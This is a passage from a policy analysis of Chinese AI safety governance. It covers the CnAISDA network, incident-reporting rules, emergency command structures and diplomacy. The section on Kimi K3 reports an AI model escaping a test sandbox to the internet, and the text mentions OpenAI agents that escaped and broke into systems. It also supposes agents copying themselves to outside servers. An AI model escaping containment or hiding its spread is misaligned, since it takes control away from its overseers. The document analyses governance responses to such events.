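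TC260's Framework 3.0 looks closer to the laboratories' work, since the Shanghai researchers had already tested for the hidden abilities it warns about. But many foreign evaluators had reported the same behaviour. The Framework has also influenced the laboratories' research. Huang and colleagues cite version 2.0 as one reason to study loss of control.

The Shanghai AI Innovation Center's role in drafting TC260's guide is a stronger link, because it gives people close to the laboratory a chance to propose requirements. It does not show which requirements they proposed or whether TC260 accepted them. The laboratory's methods would most naturally appear in TC260's planned standard on loss of control.

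Several kinds of evidence would show that the results had real regulatory influence:

- a national standard that adopts one of the laboratories' dangerous-capability tests, or uses the red and yellow lines to decide when a developer must act;
- filing instructions that tell companies to submit results from one of the laboratories;
- a contract or public tender in which the CAC or another regulator pays for frontier tests;
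- a company's statement that officials delayed, restricted or changed its model because of a laboratory's findings.

Any of the last three would be better evidence than a laboratory's name in a list of drafters. Some may already exist but be unpublished, since the CAC releases almost nothing about individual filings.

Companies may adopt this approach before regulators do. In November, Tse, Galeev and colleagues published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) wrote together. Z.AI can test its own models before anyone downloads them, when testing would do the most good. But if the company disliked the results, no state laboratory could make it delay the release.

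## What the China AI Safety and Development Association does

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. It links eight universities, laboratories and research institutes, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT. Its organisers call it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, but it does not test models or write rules in its own name. It has no publicly known staff or budget.

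### How it came about

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce AI risks, often by testing models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China sent a delegation led by a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the summit's declaration, which supported an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety.

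In Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to connect their AI safety institutes in a network that did not include China. The United States planned a November meeting to launch it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to Sheehan, AI policy contacts abroad told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to create one.

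*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how several groups sought to become China's AI safety institute in the summer and autumn of 2024. Zeng Yi, who later led the new Beijing institute, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly an AI safety institute. A similarly named group had started in Shanghai in July. Websites also appeared that claimed to belong to a Chinese institute.

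People told Sheehan that parts of the government bureaucracy competed to control the new body, but no public account identifies the ministries or explains who decided the outcome.

The government had not announced anything by November, when the international network met in San Francisco with nine countries and the European Union as its first members. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the explanations that observers discussed in private: bureaucratic friction, the organisers' wish to work with like-minded countries, and Chinese fears of founding an institute and then not being invited. Sheehan's later account most directly supports bureaucratic friction, though all three may have played a part.

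The government eventually chose a network of existing bodies. Singer and colleagues think this let it avoid favouring one institution and keep its options open. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by a Chinese policy writer who attended side events there, suggests that China's research institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not fully decided on its approach. Both explanations could be right, because an undecided government has good reason not to favour one institution. Canada, France and India also spread the work across existing institutions at around the same time, so China's design was less unusual than a comparison with Britain suggests.

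CnAISDA held its launch on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), chaired the meeting and introduced CnAISDA as the Chinese side in dialogue with institutes around the world, according to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Speakers included officials from CAICT and an MIIT laboratory, as well as Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk.

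China created its counterpart at an unlucky time, just as the future of the American institute, the most important foreign one, became less certain. The American institute's founding director had recently resigned, and at the same summit the US vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". There is no public sign that China has since joined the international network.

### Why its Chinese name says "network"

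The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" (网络, *wangluo*) is accurate, since the members keep their own leaders, funding and work.

Nobody has explained why the English name has "Association" instead. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The English name also puts safety before development, reversing the order in the Chinese name. Singer and colleagues think this may be an attempt to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

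The association goes by several English names. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, called it a "Network" in an article on its launch, and I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026) calls it the "China AI Development & Safety Association". DigiChina found an older website, dating from September 2024 or earlier, that used the identical Chinese name and listed no people or organisations, so a document from before the launch may refer to something else.

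### Members and leading figures

The founding members fall into three groups:

- Universities: Tsinghua and Peking University.
- Research laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- Institutes under MIIT: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

CCID is the unexpected member because it had played little part in international AI policy. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent industrial development interests in a group otherwise made up mostly of safety researchers.

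The published list includes no ministry, no AI company and none of the bodies around the CAC, such as TC260 and CNCERT. The institutions that define the official risks and check models before release therefore have no formal place in the network that is supposed to discuss those subjects abroad. Zeng's Beijing institute is not on the list either, though Zeng takes part through the Institute of Automation.

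CnAISDA has never announced a director. At its launch, its website listed ten experts without giving them roles. Four people stand out in accounts of how it began:

- Andrew Yao is a computer scientist at Tsinghua and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would "be eliminated" by more powerful AI if they did nothing.
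- Xue Lan advises the State Council and chaired the MOST committee that wrote the 2021 ethics norms on human control of AI.
- Fu Ying runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and has been the main public advocate for CnAISDA, although its website did not list Fu among the experts in 2025.
- Zeng Yi has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and contributed to the first International AI Safety Report.

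Three of the four work at Tsinghua, and CnAISDA uses the university's postal address and telephone number. Fu's centre, the Center for International Security and Strategy, was following the foreign institutes before CnAISDA existed. In a briefing on the San Francisco meeting, it predicted that the meeting would lead global AI governance in a new direction.

These experts give CnAISDA far better political connections than its resources would suggest, but they already had those connections. If Xue warns the State Council about a model, officials will probably listen because of Xue's standing, whether or not the warning is issued in CnAISDA's name.

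### Staff, money and the link to the NDRC

Accounts from 2025 agree that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. Geopolitechs found no secretariat or executive body and doubted that it was a concrete organisation. Its website was only in English, which is odd for a body with domestic duties. The reports of its events in 2026 come from Tsinghua's I-AIIG, so the university still seems to do much of the administrative work.

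Its legal form is equally unclear. Sheehan says it is not formally part of the government. Chinese associations normally have to register with the civil affairs authorities, but no registration for CnAISDA is publicly known, and a network of existing institutions might not need to register.

Sheehan also writes that "I and others were told" CnAISDA sits under the NDRC, but cites no document or named source. A year earlier, Singer and colleagues wrote that the NDRC might be the department that lent its support. Their paper is not fully independent confirmation, because Sheehan commented on drafts of it and may have drawn on the same conversations.

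The best public evidence of the government's role in CnAISDA is a speech by Huo Fupeng, director of the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development. In July 2025 he told a CnAISDA meeting in Shanghai that several institutions had founded the network "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement establishes that the government backed CnAISDA, but not which part of the government did so. His centre is attached to the NDRC, but he is not reported to have said that the commission supervises or pays for the network.

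The claim that CnAISDA is under the NDRC is still plausible, because the NDRC coordinates the government's AI policy and a network spanning several ministries' responsibilities would suit that role. There are also signs of other ties, since two of the eight members belong to MIIT, and I-AIIG's account of CnAISDA's main known event in 2026 mentions neither the NDRC nor its officials. "Under the NDRC" could mean anything from close supervision to sponsorship that only involves approving large events. A published budget line or founding order would settle the question.

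### What it has done so far

CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative at its launch, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages. It proposes that the United Nations be the central platform for talks on AI governance, with safety institutes helping to share good practice. It also calls for the world to have the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, and for expert panels to identify and assess global risks.

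The English version of the initiative would "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems, without mentioning thresholds, so it is the weaker commitment. Neither version makes CnAISDA responsible for this work.

The network held its largest known event on 26 July 2025, a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. None of the conference's main forums or plenary sessions had focused explicitly on safety before. The speakers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, and CAICT launched the revised company pledges there.

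CnAISDA has two activities on record for 2026. In one, on 6 March, its experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign non-profit. The forum's researchers presented ideas for international agreements on extreme AI risks and ways to verify that countries comply.

On 18 July, during the World AI Conference, CnAISDA organised a closed evening discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named misuse, long-term loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks of frontier AI, and described Tsinghua's work on automating frontier tests. A researcher from Shanghai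 AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are.

The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards and what role safety research institutions should have. The presence of foreign delegates suggests that CnAISDA had become a useful place to discuss these practical subjects. But I-AIIG reports no agreement, joint test or later programme of work. The technical results came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, which could have presented them without CnAISDA.

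CnAISDA's influence on policy is harder to judge. Singer and colleagues say advising the government is part of its purpose, and they saw the Politburo's April 2025 call for risk warning and emergency response as a sign that the group might be influencing China's leaders. The evidence for this is thin. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed that Politburo session, is from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member, and the network has published no advice to the government. Its experts may have been persuasive in private, but public evidence doesn't show whether any influence came from CnAISDA or from the experts individually.

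### How it compares with the British and American institutes

The table uses the ownership test to compare CnAISDA with its two best-known counterparts, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK staff and budget figures are from mid-2025.

| Question | CnAISDA | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Represents China in dialogue with foreign institutes, by its own description | Government body that tests models, does research and works with foreign counterparts | Government body that evaluates models and works on standards |
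| Legal power over a release | None | None known | None |
| Technical skill | Belongs to its members | More than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year | Its own evaluators |
| Access to models | None of its own known | Through cooperation with developers | Through agreements with leading American developers |
| Access to top leaders | Through well-connected individuals | Through the government department it belongs to | Through the Commerce Department |

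CnAISDA differs from the British and American bodies mainly in that they employ people to test models and can arrange access to them. They had jointly evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic even before CnAISDA's launch. If a foreign government asked CnAISDA to join such a test, CnAISDA would have to ask the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT or another member to do the work, and a developer would have to agree to cooperate. CnAISDA has no legal power, but neither of the other two bodies is known to have the power to stop a release either.

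CnAISDA is a network, like the Canadian and French institutes, and looks more ordinary beside them. Its founding text refers to catastrophic and existential risks, which makes it closer in this respect to the original British idea than some newer institutes are. France and India, for example, did not discuss loss of control when they announced their institutes.

Paul Triolo, writing for the Asia Society after the 2026 conference, thinks it may have been a mistake to ask where China's AI safety institute is, because Beijing is building a distributed system, as it has in semiconductors and biotechnology. In this system, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the testing infrastructure, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for and how to use the results in governance.

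This describes the research well but is less convincing as an account of who is responsible. Triolo acknowledges that China still has to combine these strengths into a trusted national capability for independent testing. CnAISDA includes most of the relevant researchers and would be an obvious body to do this, but it would need staff, money and a right to see the results.

### Seed, diplomatic device or stopgap

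AI Frontiers calls CnAISDA "potentially a kernel of important things to come". The British institute grew in this way, from a smaller government taskforce. CnAISDA's stated aims have become slightly broader. In 2025 its organisers spoke mainly of dialogue and collaboration with foreign institutes, while in July 2026 they also promised to advance research on frontier evaluation and the development of safety standards. But 17 months after the launch, there was still no public sign that it had the people or money to pursue these aims.

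The more sceptical view, that CnAISDA exists for diplomacy, fits the record much better. It was created partly because of the need for a foreign invitation, its founders launched it in Paris, and most of its known work has been meetings with foreigners. Geopolitechs predicted in early 2025 that its main function would be to represent China and that it was unlikely to evaluate models soon, and nothing public has contradicted this.

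The association can still be useful for safety even as a diplomatic device. It gives a foreign institute that wants to compare test methods a single point of contact for people at eight institutions. This works less well for the United States, partly because BAAI is on the US Entity List. Foreign bodies can also work with members directly, as Singapore did with BAAI on red-teaming.

The Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization might also displace CnAISDA. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The new organisation has a treaty, member states and Xi's public support, none of which CnAISDA can match. One expert in the Central European Institute of Asian Studies' collection *China's World AI Cooperation Organization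 and the future of AI governance* (2026) hopes it will take up safety testing. If it did, foreign governments would have less reason to deal with CnAISDA, a university-based network.

That is a possibility more than a forecast. The Asia Society says the new organisation is mainly meant to provide AI infrastructure and training to developing countries, and no major Western democracy has joined. CnAISDA held its closed discussion with British and American delegates two days after the signing, so it can still bring in people from countries outside the new organisation. CnAISDA is more likely to be neglected than formally replaced, because Chinese officials may give their money and attention to the larger project while CnAISDA continues to hold a few meetings a year.

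## Who must be told when an AI system goes wrong, and who responds

China has no published reporting system specifically for AI accidents. A company must report an AI failure to the authorities if the failure is also a cybersecurity incident, illegal content, a software flaw or a suspected crime. Most of these reports go to the CAC or its local offices, and the CAC also coordinates the response to cyber incidents. If a model escapes from a test without damaging anything, the company running the test probably does not have to tell anyone.

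### The incident reporting measures

The most important rules are the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. None of their 14 articles mentions AI, based on China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. The measures cover anyone who owns or manages a network in mainland China or provides a service through one, including every company with a public chatbot. The duty to report comes mainly from the Cybersecurity Law and two data laws, as Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains. The measures add the procedure and deadlines.

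The CAC's official Q&A, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), defines an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and applications on it, and that negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a hardware or software defect, or force majeure. An AI agent that wiped a hospital's records would meet this definition whether a criminal had directed it or it had misinterpreted its instructions. An agent that behaved alarmingly without causing such harm probably would not.

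The drafters seem to have had more conventional problems in mind. The typical incident in CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) is a hacker stealing a company's customer data and publishing it.

Incidents are graded at four levels of severity: especially major, major, relatively major and general. The company grades the incident itself, using numerical thresholds in an annex to the measures, and must report incidents at the top three levels. The table shows these duties and the three others most relevant to AI.

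| What has happened | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident affecting critical infrastructure, relatively major or worse | The operator | The sector's protection department and the police | 1 hour | Penalties under existing laws; heavier if a late, false or missing report leads to serious harm |
| Incident at a central Party or state body, relatively major or worse | The body concerned | Its own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | As above |
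| Incident at any other network operator, relatively major or worse | The operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | As above |
| Suspected crime | The operator | The police | Promptly, with no limit in hours | Depends on the law broken |
| Illegal content or illegal use of a generative AI service | The provider | The "relevant competent department" | No limit in hours | Warning or order to correct; suspension in serious cases |
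| Security flaw in a network product | The product's maker | MIIT's vulnerability platform | 2 days | Action by MIIT or the police under the Cybersecurity Law |

Officials also have deadlines when an incident is major or especially major. A protection department has half an hour to inform the national CAC and the police ministry, and a provincial cyberspace office has one hour to inform the national CAC. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the national CAC learns of such an incident after 90 minutes if it is an attack on a power grid, and after five hours if it happens at an ordinary technology company. This is fast, provided that someone at the company recognises the incident and grades it correctly.

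The first report only has to identify the company and the affected systems, and describe when and where the incident happened, its nature and impact, and what the company has done about it. The company can send the rest within 24 hours, including the likely cause, possible further harm, and leads such as the attacker's identity and the vulnerabilities used. It must then submit a final report on causes, damage, responsibility and lessons within 30 days after it has dealt with the incident.

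The form is better suited to reporting a hack than a runaway AI agent. It does not require details of which model was involved, what permissions it had, or whether it might have copied itself elsewhere. An official who knew to ask could still request these details under the item for "other information".

The measures also allow a lighter penalty, or none, for a company that took reasonable precautions, reported on time and reduced the damage. This is sensible, because a manager who feared punishment might otherwise grade an incident as "general" and tell nobody.

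Two other provisions might help with AI. Companies' contracts with outside security and maintenance providers must require those providers to tell them about incidents, which could cover a firm hired to test a model. The rules also encourage, but do not require, private individuals and organisations to report serious incidents, so a worried engineer could call the hotline without involving their employer. Incidents involving state secrets go through other channels, so outsiders would not see any reporting by military or classified AI projects.

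### Illegal content, software flaws and crimes

Under Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the relevant department. If a user is doing something illegal with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report that too. These duties would cover a customer who asked a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, but not clearly a model that deceived its own developer, because there may be no illegal content and no user breaking the law. The measures also don't apply to a model that has not yet been offered to the public.

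MIIT runs the system for reporting software flaws, under rules it issued with the CAC and the police ministry in 2021. A company that learns of a security vulnerability in its product has two days to report it to MIIT's platform, which passes the information to the police and CNCERT. The rules would cover a bug in the software that runs a model. It is much less clear whether they cover a weakness in the model itself, such as a prompt that reliably gets around its safeguards, because developers can't usually repair such a weakness with a single patch. Many companies would probably try to fix it through further training and not report it.

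The police receive reports of suspected crimes and are the second recipient of reports when an incident affects critical infrastructure. Under the State Council's *关键信息基础设施安全保护条例* (2021), the police ministry guides and supervises the protection of such infrastructure, while the CAC coordinates. The regulations cover energy, transport, water, finance, communications and the defence industry, among other fields. An AI developer's data centre is not automatically included, so the one-hour deadline will normally apply only if the developer's model harms somebody else's system.

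### CNCERT's part in the response

CNCERT, the national emergency response centre, hosts the CAC's new reporting channels. A company can report by calling 12387, by email or fax, or through a website, a WeChat mini-program or CNCERT's own WeChat account. The website and email addresses are on CNCERT's domain. CNCERT's technical staff are therefore likely to be among the first to see a report, even though the legal recipient is usually a provincial cyberspace office.

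Under its *互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法* (2009), MIIT entrusted CNCERT with collecting, analysing and publishing information on internet security for the telecommunications industry. CNCERT now works for the CAC. It can help to trace an attack, identify the software flaw and warn other organisations, but it has no power to order a company to shut down a model. The CAC or the police would have to do that.

This experience should be useful if an AI agent attacks a network, since many of the traces will look like those of a human hacker. It will be less useful for explaining why the agent attacked or predicting whether another copy of the model is likely to do the same, so CNCERT would need help with those questions from the developer or a laboratory such as the one in Shanghai.

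### Who takes command

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council set out the general rules for emergencies in the *National Overall Emergency Plan*, issued in February 2025 (full text in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). The plan mentions AI safety once, in a list of things that local authorities and departments should monitor, alongside the weather, epidemics, food safety and unusual movements in finance. It does not include AI among its types of emergency, but it does include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, under "accidents and disasters", the same heading as nuclear accidents and oil spills.

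The plan also sets out who commands the response. The *Emergency Response Law*, as revised in 2024, uses the same four severity levels for accidents, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

| Level | Who normally takes command | What the centre does |
|---|---|---|
| Especially major | The provincial Party committee and government | The Central Committee and State Council make the main decisions and can set up a national command |
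| Major | The provincial Party committee and government | Departments give support; a national command is possible if necessary |
| Relatively major | The city's Party committee and government | The province steps in if the city cannot cope |
| General | The county's Party committee and government | The city steps in if the county cannot cope |

The CAC, which appears in the plan under its Party name, coordinates the handling of cyber, data and information security incidents. It is the closest thing to a lead agency for a mainly digital AI accident. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, the National Health Commission would lead the medical response and the police ministry would coordinate the response to a terrorist attack. Both might treat the AI model as secondary, at least in the first days, even if other people could still use it to make a pathogen.

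Local command makes sense for a factory fire but is awkward for an AI system, because an agent that started in a Beijing company's data centre might be running on rented servers in three other provinces within an hour. When an incident crosses regional boundaries, the plan has the regions respond jointly or puts a common superior in charge. For provinces, that superior would be the central government, which in practice would probably rely on the CAC.

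Two passages in the plan could help with an unfamiliar AI emergency. Officials must immediately report any event that might become major or especially major, whatever its current level. They should also "decisively" raise the level of response to extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and unusual. A loss-of-control incident would fit that description. But both passages assume that officials already know about the event.

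The CAC has a more specialised plan for cybersecurity incidents, dating from 2017. Under it, the CAC coordinates MIIT, the police and other departments, and the leadership can create a national headquarters for the most serious cases. Organisations below the national level write their own versions. In the China University of Mining and Technology's *网络安全事件应急预案*, for example, the most serious level includes a failure of key network equipment that keeps the whole campus offline for more than 36 hours. The university plan's incident types are malicious programs, attacks, damage to information, equipment failure, disasters and "other". If a model escaped from a university laboratory without disrupting the network, the staff on duty would have to classify the incident as "other".

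MIIT has a separate plan for data security incidents in industry and telecommunications, the *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, which puts the ministry's own cybersecurity leading group in charge, under a national coordination mechanism for data security. If an AI agent stole data from a carmaker, both MIIT and the CAC could therefore be involved. The company might have to report to both, since the CAC's measures do not replace sector-specific rules.

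### TC260's emergency guide for generative AI

TC260 has written the only known national guide to emergencies at AI services. It adopted the guide on 15 September 2025 to support the generative AI measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, and published it a week later. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide has ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. A company grades an incident partly by how important the affected service and data are and how much the business has lost.

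According to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the guide also covers management measures and technical methods. A company that follows it should have decided in advance who can take the service offline and how to restore it. This is probably the guide's most useful contribution to frontier safety, because the same preparations would help with a dangerous model.

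The grading is less suitable because an agent that quietly copies itself to an outside server may not affect an important service or cost the business anything. The incident could then get a low grade, even though this is one of the most serious things an AI system could do. The guide also creates no duty to report.

### Did anyone have to report Kimi K3?

In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment.

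Who ran the test matters legally. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the American cybersecurity firm Frontier Security ran it independently of the British institute, using the institute's free sandbox software. The model did not try to break into other companies' websites. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that the model reached the internet through a configuration flaw and caused no direct harm. The same entry places the test in Britain, but its summary is AI-generated, and the location does not affect the result under Chinese law.

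Frontier Security announced its findings on Thursday 6 August, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) reports. Suppose that Moonshot first heard of them that day. Its obligations would have developed as follows:

- **In the first hour**, Moonshot would have to decide whether this was a cybersecurity incident affecting a network in China. No Chinese network is known to have suffered harm, so the one-hour duty to tell a protection department and the police would not apply.
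- **By the fourth hour**, Moonshot would have to report to the Beijing cyberspace office if there had been an incident of at least the relatively major level. With no known damage to grade, there would be nothing to report.
- **By the 24th hour**, a company that had sent a brief first report would have to complete it. Moonshot would not have sent one.
- **By the end of the second day**, Moonshot would have to tell MIIT about any vulnerability in its own product. The configuration flaw was in the test environment, which Moonshot did not make. Frontier Security also said that the model lacked guardrails, but a missing safeguard is not obviously a vulnerability in the sense of the 2021 rules.
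- **Within 30 days of the end of an incident**, the final report would fall due. Without an incident, this deadline would never start to run.

On a plain reading, nobody was required to tell any Chinese body. Frontier Security is an American company and is not known to run a network in China. The generative AI measures did not require notification either, because the reports do not describe illegal content or an illegal user. Moonshot may well have told the CAC anyway, since the international press had covered the story and the company would have expected questions. The CAC could also have used its powers over public AI services to demand an explanation.

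Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Two foreign government bodies, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, examined its hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gives 27 July as the latest planned date for releasing the weights. No published Chinese rule required Moonshot to give its own government a comparable assessment.

### The same escape inside a Chinese company

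Now suppose the same thing happens at a developer in Beijing while it is testing an unreleased model. An engineer notices that the agent has found a mistake in the sandbox's settings and is reading pages on the public internet. Nothing outside the company is damaged.

The developer is now clearly a network operator in China, and the event happened on its own network. But the definition still requires harm and a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. If the agent only read some websites, the company could reasonably conclude there was no incident. It would stop the agent, correct the settings and carry on, and the four-hour deadline would not apply.

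The answer could change if the agent had damaged the company's own systems, for example by deleting customer data or taking down a service that millions of people use. The company would then have to use the annex to determine the incident's severity level. If the incident was relatively major, the company would have four hours to tell the Beijing cyberspace office. If it was major, the Beijing office would have one more hour to tell the national CAC. The duty to report would depend on the deleted data or how long the service was down, and the escape would only be part of the explanation of the cause.

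The two-day rule is most likely to apply if the company sells its sandbox software to others, because the mistake in the settings might then count as a product flaw. MIIT would then learn that the sandbox had a weakness, but might not learn that an AI system had exploited it without being instructed to.

The promise of leniency gives a cautious company a reason to report voluntarily. But the report might lead to an inspection, delay the model's filing or reach a competitor, while staying silent would break no clear rule. A manager who expects the company to file its next model within weeks would probably keep quiet.

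### What the rules miss

The biggest gap is in reporting near misses, which can warn the government before anyone is harmed. The incident measures cover events that have already caused harm. The overall emergency plan requires early reports of events that could become serious, but someone first has to recognize the event as an emergency, and few engineers would call the local government about an AI agent that escaped during testing.

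A dangerous test result fits the definition of an incident even less. If a developer found that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, nothing would have happened yet, so there would be no incident to report. The developer might mention the result in its self-assessment when it filed a public service, but the filing standard does not require that test. TC260's examples of models breaking out of test environments come from research and industry reports, which is consistent with companies not routinely sending the committee such results.

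The measures are also about networks in China. If a Chinese company's agent shut down a hospital in Jakarta, the company would have a clear duty to report only if its own network or China's interests suffered as well. It might go to the police if it suspected a crime. But no Chinese rule on AI incidents is known to require the company to warn the hospital or the Indonesian government. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke calls for direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information. The US–China incident channel announced in September could also help, though it would not establish when a company must report.

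Open weights create a different problem, because the developer may not know who is running the model. If a bank in Shenzhen downloads Kimi K3 and its copy damages the bank's systems, the bank has to report the incident as the operator. The measures don't require the developer, Moonshot, to report it, or require the bank or the regulator to tell Moonshot. A second bank could then have the same accident with the same model. Open models can also help the people who respond to incidents. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents, because the more restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work.

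The CAC could close some of these gaps without waiting for the AI law. It wrote the measures and their annex, so it could add an AI system's escape from a test environment, or its interference with monitoring, to the events that companies must report regardless of damage. Dangerous test results would be harder to cover, since a duty to report them would give companies an incentive to stop looking for them. The CAC would also have to require companies to run certain tests.

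### Would central control help in an AI disaster?

Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, argues that China's central authority over infrastructure and business may put it in a better position than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cautions that neither government appears ready for a loss-of-control incident. Both remarks come from The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which credits experts who spoke to The Guardian. The original is probably the Guardian report that ChinaTechNews reposted two days earlier, on 19 September, as *China bogeyman looms large over American firms' AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

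A more popular version of Su's argument is that Beijing could simply shut the system down. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times story by Lily Kuo carried in The Straits Times, describes the imagined response as cutting the power, imposing an internet blackout and rounding up those responsible. The government has the means to do this. The main telecommunications carriers are state-owned, and after the 2009 riots in Ürümqi the authorities cut off most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months. Under the overall emergency plan, officials can also close businesses, seal off areas, requisition property and call on specialised military units.

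These powers would be valuable if a dangerous agent were running in a known data centre in China. A Chinese official could act before resolving any legal questions, while an American official would have to find a legal basis for an order, and the company might challenge it in court. The advantage is smaller if the agent has copied itself to servers abroad or is hidden among ordinary traffic. A national blackout would not reach foreign servers, and it would also cut off hospitals, banks and the engineers trying to trace the agent.

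Central control also depends on bad news reaching the central government. The emergency plan forbids local officials to delay, falsify, conceal or omit reports, or to obstruct others from sending urgent ones. The list is presumably this detailed because officials have done all of these things. An AI company has similar reasons to keep an embarrassing accident quiet, and it could conceal a near miss without breaking the reporting rules.

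There is little sign that the authorities have prepared specifically for loss of control. After the World AI Conference in July, the Asia Society reported that regulators were still concerned mainly with information security and content, and much less with catastrophic misuse or systems escaping human control. Wang sees some change, because this year the government has paid more attention to what AI systems do as well as to the content they produce. CAICT acknowledged in January that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that traditional management methods suited it poorly.

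Su and Wang could both be right, because Su compares China with the United States and Wang asks whether either is ready. Su's argument is convincing for a visible emergency inside China, such as an AI agent attacking a power grid, where the CAC, the police and the provincial government would know their roles. Wang's view fits the evidence better for a loss of control that is hard to notice. The government would need to hear about the problem early and have people who could tell how far the system had spread, and its published rules don't guarantee either. No national drill for a loss-of-control incident is publicly known.

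## Who speaks for China on AI risk abroad

The foreign ministry usually speaks for China on AI risk abroad, but it did not lead the most important talks of 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator with Washington, led the Chinese side when China and the United States discussed AI in New York in September. The two governments then agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but neither has announced which Chinese body will run them.

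### The foreign ministry's part

The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates the ministry's work on AI. According to Sheehan, the department's head also holds the title "coordinator for AI affairs" (外交部人工智能事务协调员). Sheehan does not name the current holder. The role covers AI affairs within the ministry, so the coordinator has no authority over the CAC or the NDRC.

The ministry's spokespeople state China's official position. In September 2026 the ministry rejected American AI companies' calls to slow development and warned against "spreading panic", according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能"共同风险"* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Such statements show what China wants other governments to hear, but contain little about specific models or capabilities.

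The Asia Society says the ministry relies heavily for expertise on outside think tanks such as Tsinghua's I-AIIG, where Xue Lan is founding dean and Fu Ying is honorary dean. Xue and Fu also helped create CnAISDA, which deals with foreign AI safety institutes. A foreign official could therefore hear the same view from the ministry and CnAISDA and mistake it for wide agreement in Beijing, when it came from a few people at one university.

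### How the lead has moved

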